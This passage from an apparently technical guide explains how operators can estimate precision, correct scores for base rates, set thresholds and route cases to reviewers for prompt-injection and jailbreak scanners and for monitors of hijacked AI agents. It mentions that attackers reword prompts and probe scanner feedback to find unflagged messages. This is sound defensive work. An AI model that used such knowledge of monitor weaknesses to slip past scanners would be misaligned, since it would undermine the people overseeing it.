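The operator should keep part of each group out of all tuning. If the operator fine-tunes on support requests, for example, the final test should include harmless security questions from somewhere else, such as a public forum. The operator should rerun the whole test whenever the vendor updates the model or the product starts to accept a new kind of text. Scoring a few dozen prompts from the new source before launch can reveal a problem like the blocked password confirmation while it is still easy to fix.

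## Estimating how many flags will be right

An operator can measure a scanner's recall and false-positive rate in testing, but the share of its flags that will be right in live use also depends on the base rate of attacks. Suppose a scanner catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts. The table shows the results for 100,000 prompts at three base rates.

| Attacks among the prompts | Attacks flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Flags that are right |
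|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10%) | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 950 | 990 | 49% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |

The scanner is equally good in every row. Precision falls because there are fewer attacks to catch, while the number of false alarms hardly changes. The general formula is:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

At a base rate of 0.1%, raising recall to 100% would increase precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would increase it to 49%. Verdicts of "harmless" are far more reliable. In the bottom row, only 5 of the 98,906 unflagged prompts are attacks.

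Security engineers faced this problem before prompt scanners existed. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considers a hypothetical small computer network that produces a million log records a day, 20 of them caused by intruders. For two thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag only about one harmless record in 100,000. Axelsson also expects that a security officer who sees mostly false alarms will soon ignore them all, and mentions old advice to defeat burglar alarms in the daytime, when the staff are used to false ones.

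### Why test results look better than live results

Most test sets contain a far higher proportion of attacks than live traffic does. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examines eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked or misbehaving AI agents. In the test sets that included normal samples as well as attacks or anomalies, the attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the samples, and no evaluation varied that share.

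In PIDS-Bench, 53% of the main test prompts are attacks. Shire and Kim calculated their detectors' precision at lower base rates. DeBERTa's precision fell from 0.893 with 10% attacks to 0.431 with 1% and 0.070 with 0.1%. DistilBERT's fell from 0.813 to 0.284 and then 0.038. Both detectors have an F1 above 0.98 on the main test, but if only 0.1% of prompts were attacks, more than nine in ten of their flags would be wrong.

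A detector with a good AUROC can also have low precision. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained had an AUROC of 0.879, about the same as the scanner in the hundred-prompt example. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, its precision would be 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every real one. If 0.1% were hijacked, its precision would be 0.4%.

Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured the effect directly, using financial data instead of prompts. Their detector treated a large, sudden price movement as a sign of an official economic announcement, and they could check each detection against the real announcement dates. They ran it on three sets of candidate dates.

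| Candidate dates | Share with a real announcement | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 100% |
| First Fridays of the month | 82% | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month | 10.5% | 18% |

Averaging the first two results gives a predicted precision of 95.5% for the third set. The formula gives 17.7%, using the recall measured on that set and a false-positive rate of 36%. The first test could not have measured that false-positive rate, because every candidate date was real and no flag could be a false alarm. Testing a scanner only on known jailbreaks likewise cannot measure its false-positive rate.

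Precision depends on the kind of harmless sessions a detector sees as well as on the base rate. The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of harmless sessions chosen to be difficult. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all difficult.

The mix of harmless prompts also matters for DeBERTa, which flagged about 1.2% of the harmless prompts in the main test but 31% of the security-related ones from public collections. If security questions made up 5% of a product's harmless traffic, the overall false-positive rate would be about 2.7%, and precision at a base rate of 0.1% would be about 3.5% instead of 7%.

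### Correcting a score for the real base rate

The same reasoning applies to a single score. Suppose a vendor calibrated its scanner on 10,000 attacks and 10,000 harmless prompts, and 970 of the attacks and 30 of the harmless prompts scored 0.97. That score is well calibrated on that set, since 97% of the prompts that received it are attacks.

In live traffic with a base rate of 0.1%, the same 10,000 attacks would arrive among 9,990,000 harmless prompts, and about 29,970 of those harmless prompts would score 0.97. Only 970 of the 30,940 prompts with that score, or about 3%, would be attacks.

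The calculation is shorter with *odds*, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. A score of 0.97 corresponds to odds of 0.97 / 0.03 = 32.3. The real odds of an attack are 0.001 / 0.999, or 1 to 999. Multiplying the two gives odds of 0.032, which is a probability of 0.032 / 1.032 = 3.1%.

| Score on balanced data | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 0.1% |
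|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 50% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.97 | 78% | 25% | 3.1% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9.0% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

If the calibration data wasn't balanced, the operator must also divide by the odds of an attack in that data. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the general rule, which for two classes is:

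corrected odds = odds of the score × (real odds of an attack / odds of an attack in the calibration data)

If 20% of the calibration data are attacks, for example, the odds of an attack in that data are 1 to 4, and a score of 0.97 becomes 11% instead of 3.1%. A score calibrated on a random sample of the product's own traffic needs no correction, because it reflects the real base rate.

Many operators won't know what mix of classes a score is based on, especially if a general-purpose language model produced it. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) handles this with an *implicit prior*, the mix of classes consistent with the model's own probabilities. This kind of correction can't change a score of exactly 0 or 1, because multiplying odds of zero or infinity leaves them unchanged.

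An operator with a labelled pilot sample can also fit the correction directly. The correction adds the same number, *b*, to the log-odds of every score, so it is Platt scaling with *a* fixed at 1. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026), which deals with medical decisions, chooses the *b* that makes the average corrected score equal the share of positive cases in the pilot. Going from balanced data to a base rate of 0.1% requires a *b* of about −6.9.

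Small calibration errors near the top of the scale matter more after the correction. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that the correction leaves an error the same size in log-odds but can make it larger or smaller in probability. If a scanner returns 0.99 when the right figure for balanced data is 0.97, it is off by two percentage points. At a base rate of 0.1%, the corrected figure is 9%, three times the 3% it should be.

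### When the correction fails

The correction assumes that only the proportions of attacks and harmless prompts have changed. Attacks and harmless prompts must each still resemble those in the calibration data. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) calls a change in proportions alone *prior probability shift*.

Saerens and colleagues call the assumption natural if the training set's builders chose examples only by class. Makers of scanner test sets often choose by content as well, taking attacks from published collections and harmless prompts on particular topics. The assumption also fails when a product adds a language or file format, or when attackers reword their prompts to avoid the scanner. In these cases the false-positive rate or recall changes too, and the operator has to measure it again.

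Operators can check the assumption for harmless prompts fairly easily, because almost any random sample of live traffic is mostly harmless. If 1% of the harmless prompts in the calibration data scored above 0.9, but 6% of a random live sample does, and reviewers find that nearly all of those high-scoring live prompts are harmless, the corrected scores will be far too high. Checking the assumption for attacks is harder because it requires a collection of real attacks on the product.

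### How repeated checks add up

Scanners often check a long text in pieces and flag the whole text if they flag any piece. If the false-positive rate is *p* per piece, or *window*, and the errors are independent, a harmless text with *N* windows has this chance of a false alarm:

1 − (1 − p)^N

If Meta's Prompt Guard 2 had a false-positive rate of 1% per piece, a harmless document that it reads in 20 pieces would have an 18% chance of being flagged. With 402 pieces, the chance would be 98%.

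That last example comes from Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*. Their detector, DeFuse, looks for hidden instructions that wait for a trigger, such as the user saying "thanks". It scores a 15-word window, moves the window forward five words at a time, and keeps the highest score. The researchers tested it at a threshold of 0.5 on 500 harmless documents of each length. A constant false-positive rate of about 2% per window fits their results closely.

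| Words | Windows | Harmless documents flagged | Formula with p = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | 4.0% |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | 30.5% |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 86.2% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 98.4% | 98.2% |
| 2,000 | 398 | 100% | 100% |

DeFuse still ranked the 2,000-word documents almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.998, even though it flagged every harmless one. A threshold set on short texts therefore doesn't carry over to long ones. A threshold that flagged about 5% of harmless e-mails also flagged 46% of Wikipedia articles and 84% of much longer government reports.

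The formula also works in reverse. To keep the false-positive rate for a whole document at α, the rate per window must be:

1 − (1 − α)^(1/N)

A 1% false alarm rate for a document of 402 windows corresponds to a rate of 0.0025% per window, or one false alarm in 40,000 windows. Few operators have enough labelled text to measure so low a rate, so measuring false alarms on whole documents, grouped by length, is more practical.

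False alarms accumulate in the same way over the steps of an AI agent's task. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a monitor from Meta that uses a language model to check whether each of an agent's actions serves the user's goal. It flags the whole session if any action fails. With Llama 3.3 70B, it flagged 90% of hijacked sessions in AgentDojo, but also 17% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, under 10% of its flags would be right.

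The recall, false-positive rate and base rate in any such calculation must all refer to the same unit. An operator can't combine a false-positive rate per window with a base rate per document. Axelsson's base rate, for instance, counts ten log records for each intrusion because the hypothetical detector judged records one by one.

False positives also add up across categories and scanners. If a scanner has ten categories, each with a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors, it will flag 9.6% of harmless prompts in at least one category. With three scanners whose rates are 1%, 2% and 5%, the chance that at least one flags a harmless prompt is 7.8% if their errors are independent. It falls to 5% if the errors overlap completely, and can't exceed 8%, the sum of the three rates.

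Real scanners probably fall in between, because their errors are correlated. The same security vocabulary set off all the detectors that Shire and Kim trained, so a second scanner may raise many of the same false alarms as the first.

That overlap limits the increase in false alarms, but it also makes agreement between scanners less informative. Suppose an operator acts only if two scanners, each with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, both flag a prompt. If their errors were independent, both would flag 90% of attacks and 0.01% of harmless prompts. At a base rate of 0.1%, about 90% of their joint flags would be right. If the two scanners made exactly the same errors, precision would stay at 8.7%. The operator can measure how much their false alarms overlap by running both scanners on the same harmless prompts and counting how many both flag.

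### Estimating the base rate

Once a scanner is running, the easiest way to estimate its precision is to label a random sample of its flags. If 17 of 200 sampled flags are attacks, precision is about 8.5%. This method doesn't require the formula, but an operator still needs the base rate to predict precision before launch or to estimate how many attacks the scanner misses.

The number of flags is a poor substitute for the base rate because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed attacks. In the bottom row of this section's first table, the scanner flags 1,094 prompts out of 100,000. Counting every flag as an attack would give a base rate of 1.1%, eleven times the true figure.

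The 17 attacks in the sample of 200 flagged prompts suggest that the 1,094 flags contain about 93 attacks, but the sample doesn't measure how many attacks are among the other 98,906 prompts. If reviewers also label 2,000 random unflagged prompts and find no attacks, the true share of attacks among unflagged prompts could still be as high as about 0.15%, which would mean 148 missed attacks. The base rate would then be between about 0.09% and 0.24%, and recall between about 39% and 100%, even before allowing for the uncertainty in the flagged sample.

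Labelling more unflagged prompts makes the estimate more precise. Sampling them by score range, as in the calibration check, needs fewer labels for the same precision. The operator can take extra prompts from just below the threshold, where misses may be more common, and some from the lowest scores to catch misses there too.

The sample should also cover both ordinary and busy days. One person who retries a jailbreak 50 times can raise a small product's base rate for the day, so it helps to count the accounts that send attacks as well as the attack prompts.

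If privacy rules forbid staff to read prompts, the operator can try to work backwards from the share of prompts the scanner flags:

base rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate)

With 1.094% of prompts flagged, a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, the formula correctly estimates that 0.1% of prompts are attacks. But if the live false-positive rate were 1.2%, the scanner would flag 1.29% of prompts, and the formula, still assuming 1%, would give 0.31%. If the live rate were 0.9%, the formula would give a negative number. The method is therefore nearly useless when attacks are much rarer than false alarms.

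Saerens and colleagues propose another method that needs no new labels. It starts with the base rate in the training data, corrects every live score for that rate, and averages the corrected scores to get a new base rate. It then corrects the original scores for the new rate, and repeats this until the estimate settles.

They compared both methods on artificial data, using a classifier trained on a balanced set. When the true base rate was 50%, both estimates were within about one percentage point. When it was 10%, their method gave 14.7% and the method based on the share flagged gave 18.1%. They didn't test lower base rates, and in many products attacks probably make up far less than 10% of prompts. In a simulation in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, the repeated correction was less accurate when the scores were less well calibrated, but still much better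 than no correction.

### Why a pasted prompt is different

People who paste a prompt into a scanner's test page usually have a reason to suspect it. If half of the prompts pasted there are attacks, the base rate is 50%, and a score of 0.97 calibrated on balanced data needs no correction. For a random live prompt, with a base rate of 0.1%, the same score means about a 3% chance of an attack. The difference comes from what the person knew before scanning, such as who sent the prompt or what happened after it was sent.

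Even for a pasted prompt, 97% is probably too high. The harmless prompts that people paste often look like attacks, so the scanner will wrongly flag a larger share of them than of ordinary prompts. DeBERTa flagged 31% of the harmless security-related prompts from public collections. If the scanner flags the same share of harmless pasted prompts and catches 98% of attacks, about 76% of its flags on the page will be right.

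The chance that a flag is right also depends on where the prompt came from. If support staff paste in messages from users who complain about being blocked, and only 5% of those messages are attacks, a balanced score of 0.97 means a 63% chance that the message is an attack. Even 63% is too high if the same scanner did the blocking, because the message reached the support queue because of its score, and getting 0.97 again on the test page adds no new evidence.

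## Setting thresholds and sending cases to reviewers

Once operators know roughly how often the scanner errs and how common attacks are, they can choose the score at which the product acts. The vendor's default is only a starting point. 0DIN calls its own default of 0.5 "not a safe unsupervised auto-block setting" on realistic traffic, because if 1% of prompts were attacks, only about one in 11 flagged prompts would be an attack.

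The work has six steps:

1. Write down what a wrong block and a missed attack each cost.
2. Run the scanner on live traffic and log its scores without blocking anything.
3. Label a sample of the logged prompts.
4. Choose a threshold using one part of the sample.
5. Confirm it on the other part.
6. Start enforcing it, and monitor the results.

### What vendors advise

Three vendors publish tuning advice that covers some of these steps.

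| Vendor | Where to start | What to examine | How to adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare | Log requests that score under 40 | The prompts that triggered the rule | Try 25 if there are false alarms or 50 if attacks get through, then block |
| Google Cloud | "Inspect only", with the injection and jailbreak filter on medium | Logs, known good and bad prompts, typical traffic | Switch to high if false alarms persist |
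| 0DIN | A threshold of 0.5 | A few hundred labelled prompts from the product's own traffic | Compare recall and false-positive rate at each threshold |

Cloudflare's method is the quickest, but the events that triggered the rule include only false alarms and caught attacks, not missed ones. An operator who looks only at those events will keep finding reasons to flag fewer prompts. On Cloudflare's scale that means lowering the threshold, because low scores mean danger. To find missed attacks, someone also has to read prompts that scored above 40. Cloudflare also suggests adding a second signal, for example blocking prompts that score under 30 only if the request seems to come from a bot.

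Google Cloud offers three levels, so an operator who finds medium too strict and high too lenient can't choose a point in between. Its "Inspect only" mode is useless unless the operator has turned on Cloud Logging. 0DIN's guide is the most complete, with code for the comparison and advice on costs and sample sizes. But none of the three vendors tells operators to test the chosen setting on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

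### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that a prompt is an attack. Blocking the prompt is a mistake only if it is harmless, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × C_false, where C_false is the cost of a wrong block. Allowing it is a mistake only if it is an attack, so the expected cost of allowing is p × C_miss. Blocking is cheaper when:

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

Solving for p gives the rule:

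block when p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a wrong block. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the threshold is 1 / 21, or about 0.05. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5, and if a wrong block is 20 times as bad as a miss, it is about 0.95.

The expected harm from a missed attack depends on what happens after it passes the scanner. If the model behind the scanner refuses nine in ten jailbreaks by itself, the average miss does about a tenth as much harm as a successful attack. A miss does more harm if the model can send payments than if it can only suggest recipes, so one company may need different thresholds for two products that use the same scanner.

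The rule works only if p is calibrated for live traffic. An operator who simply typed 0.05 into the scanner's settings would probably block far too much. Suppose the vendor calibrated its scores on equal numbers of attacks and harmless prompts. After the correction for the base rate, a cost ratio of 20 leads to these thresholds on the vendor's scale:

| Attacks among live prompts | Block above |
|---|---|
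| 10% | 0.31 |
| 1% | 0.83 |
| 0.1% | 0.98 |

In the last row, a prompt that scores 0.97 should go through. Its real chance of being an attack is about 3%, which is too low to justify a block even though missing an attack is treated as 20 times as bad as blocking a harmless prompt.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply the same rule to network security alerts. They assume that a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 0.09. In their simulation, the rule cut the weighted total of errors by orders of magnitude compared with an analyst who acts only on uncalibrated scores of 0.7 or more. This is weak evidence about real analysts, because the simulated analyst was a fixed threshold and the test weighted errors by the same ratio that produced the 0.09. They also added a safety rule that escalates uncertain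 alerts with probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55, but it could never change a decision because the 0.09 threshold already escalates those alerts.

An operator without calibrated scores can set the threshold by counting errors instead. 0DIN suggests weighting missed attacks and false positives by how much harm each does, then choosing the threshold with the lowest weighted total. The counts should reflect live traffic, because a sample that is half attacks makes misses look much more common than they are.

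0DIN reports a recall of 88% and a false-positive rate of 9% at its default threshold. If 1% of 10,000 prompts are attacks, the scanner misses 12 attacks and flags 891 harmless prompts. Suppose a miss does 20 times as much harm as a wrong block. If each wrong block counts as 1 unit of harm, automatic blocking results in 12 × 20 + 891 = 1,131 units, compared with 2,000 without a scanner. If only 0.1% of the prompts are attacks, the totals are about 923 with automatic blocking and 200 without a scanner. The operator would then need a much higher threshold, or a use for the flags other than blocking.

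### Fixing a false-positive rate instead

Many operators can't estimate the harm from a missed attack, but they know how many wrong blocks their users will tolerate. They can choose a threshold from that number alone. For example, with 1,000 harmless prompts and a limit of 1%, the operator sorts the prompts by score and sets the threshold just above the eleventh highest score, so that at most ten prompts score at or above it.

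This method needs good ranking but not calibration. It works equally well on a probability, a risk score with an unknown formula or a number that a language model wrote, as long as higher scores mean greater risk. Tied scores can cause problems, as they did in the hundred-prompt example. 0DIN warns that most SusFactor scores are close to 0 or 1, so a very low false-positive rate requires a threshold near 0.99, which greatly reduces recall.

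The share of harmless prompts that an operator can tolerate being flagged depends on volume. A product that receives 50,000 harmless prompts a day would wrongly block 500 of them at a rate of 1%. If flagged prompts go to a team that can read 200 a day, the rate has to stay below 0.4%, even before counting real attacks. After choosing a rate, the operator should check what share of attacks the scanner still catches. If it catches only one in five, switching scanners may help more than changing the threshold.

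### How many prompts to label

A sample with no false alarms doesn't prove that the scanner never raises any. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 harmless prompts would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. So 300 prompts without a false alarm still allow a rate of about 1%. In general, a clean sample of *n* prompts allows a rate of up to about 3 / *n*:

| Harmless prompts, none flagged | The true rate could still be |
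|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

0DIN recommends testing with at least 100 attacks and 100 harmless prompts, and preferably 300 of each. To tell a false-positive rate of 2% from one of 5%, it recommends 1,000 of each, which is sound advice. With 300 harmless prompts, a measured 2% could mean a true rate of about 1% to 4%, and a measured 5% could mean about 3% to 8%. These ranges overlap, but the ranges for 1,000 harmless prompts do not.

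0DIN's sample code estimates this uncertainty by randomly resampling the labelled prompts, which works well when the sample contains some errors. If it contains none, every resample also contains none, and the code prints a range from 0.0% to 0.0%. The 3 / *n* rule is the better choice in that case.

A random sample of live traffic contains few attacks, so the operator has to add some to measure recall, either from past incidents or from public datasets that the vendor didn't use for training. 0DIN names three public datasets it used to train SusFactor, so operators can avoid testing on those, but it can't fully list the data behind the base model.

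Operators need to choose a threshold on one part of the labeled sample and confirm it on another, because the best of two dozen candidates did well partly by luck. All the messages from one user, and all the variants of one attack, should go into the same part. Otherwise the second part contains near copies of prompts in the first, which makes the threshold too easy to confirm. Suppose a threshold flags 1% of the harmless prompts in the first part and 25 of 1,000 in the second. The true rate is then probably between 1.7% and 3.7%, so the threshold has failed. An operator who adjusts it until the results on the second part also look good has used that part for tuning, and needs newly labeled prompts to confirm the result.

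### Allow, review or block

Operators can also send a prompt to a human reviewer. Suppose the reviewer judges it correctly at a cost of C_review. Review then has a lower expected cost than allowing when p is above C_review / C_miss, and a lower expected cost than blocking when p is below 1 − C_review / C_false. If a wrong block (C_false) costs 1, a miss (C_miss) costs 20 and a review costs 0.2, the operator minimizes expected cost by allowing prompts with p below 0.01, reviewing those between 0.01 and 0.80, and blocking the rest.

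The middle range of scores, which go to a reviewer, shrinks as reviews become more expensive or reviewers make more mistakes. The range disappears if a review costs the operator as much as a wrong block. The calculation also assumes that the prompt can wait for a review. An agent's payment can wait an hour for approval, but a chat message usually can't, so a chatbot may have to answer first and have someone review the message later. A later review can stop a repeat offender but not the first attack. Cloudflare's middle option, a challenge the visitor must pass, avoids the wait for a reviewer but mainly deters bots.

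A scanner's *coverage* is the share of cases it decides without a person. A stricter confidence cut-off lowers coverage and usually leaves fewer errors among the automatic decisions. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) shows that, for two models, the number of errors left depends heavily on the data. The models are Jev, the commercial model that did poorly in eBay's calibration test, and Laya, an open-source model. Both return a verdict and a separate confidence value. Each model was given five similar posts with known labels before each decision, and only verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.8 were accepted.

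| Model and data | Accuracy on all posts | Coverage | Accuracy on accepted posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev, Bluesky posts | 86.7% | 71.9% | 94.3% |
| Jev, tweets (OLID) | 73.5% | 54.6% | 85.5% |
| Jev, social media posts (HateXplain) | 66.1% | 48.3% | 74.9% |
| Laya, Bluesky posts | 66.0% | 19.2% | 63.4% |

An operator can't reuse a cut-off of 0.8 from another product and expect the same error rate. Out of 10,000 posts, Jev would make about 410 wrong automatic decisions on the Bluesky data and about 1,210 on HateXplain, even with reviewers reading far more of the HateXplain posts. Laya's accepted verdicts were slightly less accurate than its verdicts overall, so sending its unsure cases to reviewers would have been no better than picking cases at random.

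### UniGuard's deferral test

A threshold can also fail when the input changes. Pham and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with UniGuard, their small guard model. The model decided a case alone if its confidence reached a threshold, and otherwise deferred it to a person or a stronger model. They tuned the threshold on familiar formats, such as prompts, conversations and records of AI agents' actions, for the best F1 with at least 80% coverage.

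The researchers tuned the threshold separately for two versions of UniGuard. One version was trained with an extra penalty when its confidence didn't match how reliably it recognised the same case in other formats. The penalty was twice as heavy for overconfidence as for underconfidence. The researchers then applied each threshold, unchanged, to three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies.

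| Benchmark | Coverage without the penalty | F1 on accepted cases | Coverage with the penalty | F1 on accepted cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 34.1% | 87.5 | 73.3% | 75.0 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 41.9% | 79.9 | 78.4% | 67.2 |
| DynaBench | 40.7% | 85.4 | 75.9% | 82.3 |

An operator who planned for reviewers to read at most 2,000 of every 10,000 cases would have sent them about 6,600 on ATBench without the penalty and 2,700 with it. The version without the penalty had a higher F1 on the cases it accepted, but it accepted far fewer cases, probably the easiest ones. Pham and colleagues don't report how the two versions compare at equal coverage. The test therefore shows that calibration kept the reviewers' workload closer to plan, but not that it made the automatic decisions more accurate.

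Deferral also helped less in some settings than others. On PolicyGuardBench, the calibrated version had an F1 of 64.8 on all cases and 67.2 on the ones it accepted, so sending a fifth of the cases to reviewers only slightly improved the score on the rest. All three benchmarks cover agent records or written policies, so the figures may not carry over to a scanner for single prompts.

### When people improve the result

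Sending cases to reviewers helps only if people do better than the model on those cases. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind by having people and an AI system check the factual accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by AI. The AI system was right 87.7% of the time and a majority vote of human raters 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI system's confidence was 62% or less, it was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. Giving just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

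The reported gain is probably a little too high, because the researchers picked the 62% cut-off from among those that worked best on the same sentences used to measure the gain. The gain also depended on confidence scores that were fairly well calibrated. When a scanner gives both a written score and a token probability, Hu's results suggest that the token probability is better for choosing which cases to defer.

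If reviewers can't read the whole queue, the order of cases matters. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) found that, in every language tested, fully automatic moderation would either remove a lot of harmless content or miss much of the hate speech, but the models did rank hateful posts near the top. In a simulation, moderators started with posts that had both a high hate score and high early engagement. Preventing most exposure to hate speech took about 1,000 moderators for German, and a similar effect for Arabic took at least ten times as many. A scanner's operator could likewise start with high-scoring prompts from the accounts that can do the most damage.

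### Errors that never reach the queue

Reviewers who read only prompts with mid-range scores will miss errors that the scanner scored close to 0 or 1. Most of the false alarms that DeBERTa raised on harmless security-related prompts had such scores, as did most of the attacks that the larger Prompt Guard 2 model missed.

The operator needs to audit random samples of the prompts that the scanner blocked or allowed without review. Auditing blocked prompts takes fairly little work, since a sample of 100 is enough to show whether nearly all of them are attacks or half are harmless. Auditing allowed prompts takes longer because missed attacks are rare. If 300 random allowed prompts a week contain no attacks, up to about 1% of allowed prompts could still be attacks. After ten such weeks, that limit falls to about 0.1%, provided the traffic and the scanner haven't changed.

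User reports can supplement the audits, and Google Cloud recommends giving people a way to report wrong blocks. But attackers don't report their own successful attacks, and some users will leave instead of reporting a wrong block. The number of reports is therefore a poor estimate of how often the scanner misses attacks or blocks harmless prompts.

### How reviewers use the scanner's verdict

Audits work best if the reviewer can't see the scanner's verdict. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a Microsoft experiment in which 167 professional security analysts sorted suspicious e-mails. One group saw an AI agent's verdict and a short explanation for each e-mail. They had also read that the agent's "malicious" verdicts were right about 80% of the time and its "not malicious" verdicts about 95%. A control group worked without the agent.

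The agent made no mistakes on the original e-mails, so Bono planted wrong verdicts with plausible explanations. When a planted verdict cleared a malicious e-mail, the analysts who saw it missed the threat 46% of the time, compared with 17% for the control group. When a planted verdict flagged a harmless e-mail, they accepted the false alarm 54% of the time, and the control group made the same mistake 48% of the time. That difference isn't statistically significant, but each analyst saw only one planted false alarm, so the experiment could have missed a sizeable effect.

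Bono concludes that analysts needn't look at e-mails the agent has cleared, because their review adds little. But the same results also support showing reviewers a few cleared items with the verdict hidden, because the control group caught 83% of the threats that the agent had wrongly cleared.

Bono's analysts saw overall accuracy figures but no confidence score for each e-mail. Jain and colleagues tested such scores by showing raters different parts of the AI's output. Search results and quoted evidence raised the average rater's accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. This material helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. When raters saw the AI's verdict and its confidence, they did better than unassisted raters if the AI was right but worse if it was wrong. Showing the verdict alone had no statistically significant harmful effect.

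The AI's confidence on these sentences was never above 62%, so people deferred to it even when it displayed a low score. In a later round with more practised raters, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence together made raters less accurate than they were without help. These were paid online raters checking facts, so the size of the effect may differ for security staff.

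In a smaller study, *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026), 12 analysts and 12 graduate students each judged 16 security alerts. They were right 65% of the time when they saw only a confidence display, and 82% when they could also open a written explanation. With the confidence display alone, 42% of participants said they glanced at it but rarely looked into the details. Nobody worked without AI help, so the study can't show whether the confidence display was better than no AI help.

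Other experiments suggest that people don't simply follow an AI's confidence score. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams of people and AI answering questions, and found that the AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to its answer. Explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. In an exploratory analysis in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least sure of their own, and 35.9% when they were most sure. New reviewers may therefore defer to the scanner more than experienced ones.

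People can also resist a confident AI. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people judged whether personal stories were true, with help from what they believed was an AI lie detector. The more confident the prediction, the further people moved away from it, especially if it accused the writer of lying. This may be partly because an extreme prediction leaves more room on the scale to disagree. The researchers also point to the social cost of calling someone a liar, which a reviewer reading an anonymous prompt may not feel.

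Operators who show scores to reviewers should correct any miscalibration first. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust, Reliance* (2024), people made less use of an AI that understated its confidence, and so gained less accuracy from its help.

On this evidence, a reviewer should see the prompt, the written policy and the relevant context, and record a judgement, before seeing the score. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which asking people for an initial decision reduced over-reliance. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, over-reliance on automated systems seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. Operators can measure over-reliance in their own team by adding to the queue a few prompts with known labels and deliberately wrong scores, as Bono did with e-mails.

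### Monitoring and re-testing after updates

Once blocking begins, the operator should record the score, threshold, scanner version and action for every prompt. A sudden rise in the share of prompts blocked could mean an attack campaign, a new group of customers or a change in the scanner, and these records help to tell them apart. 0DIN warns that a threshold tuned in a quiet period may be too lenient during a campaign. When attacks make up a larger share of prompts, blocking is justified at a lower score.

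A model update can suddenly make a good threshold wrong. OpenAI warns that policies based on its category scores "may need recalibration over time". Its examples use the model name omni-moderation-latest, which doesn't identify a fixed version, so the model may be upgraded without any visible change in an operator's code. Scoring the same 50 prompts every day is an easy way to notice an upgrade. A small classifier should return almost identical scores until it is updated, while a language model that writes its own score may vary a little even without an update.

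Before switching to a new version, the operator should run both versions on the same labelled prompts. Suppose the old version flagged 1% of harmless prompts at 0.90, and the new one flags 4% at 0.90 but 1% at 0.97. A fair comparison uses the old version's recall at 0.90 and the new version's recall at 0.97. If both thresholds stayed at 0.90, the new version might look better at catching attacks only because it flags more prompts of every kind. The operator can then log the new version's scores on live traffic for a week or two while the old version still makes the decisions.

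0DIN recommends recalibrating with freshly labelled prompts about once a quarter and after every new version. It also advises rechecking the list of training data, since a new version may have been trained on prompts that the operator uses for testing. If the best threshold has moved a lot, the operator should find out why before adopting it, because the new sample may be unrepresentative.

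## Deciding what users see and limiting what probing reveals

An operator has to decide how much of a scanner's result to show users. Suppose a teacher asks a school's chatbot for help with a lesson on online fraud, and the scanner returns "jailbreak, 0.97". If the chatbot explains that a security check stopped the message, the teacher can reword it or complain. But someone who wants to misuse the chatbot gets the same explanation, and can use it to learn which messages the scanner doesn't flag.

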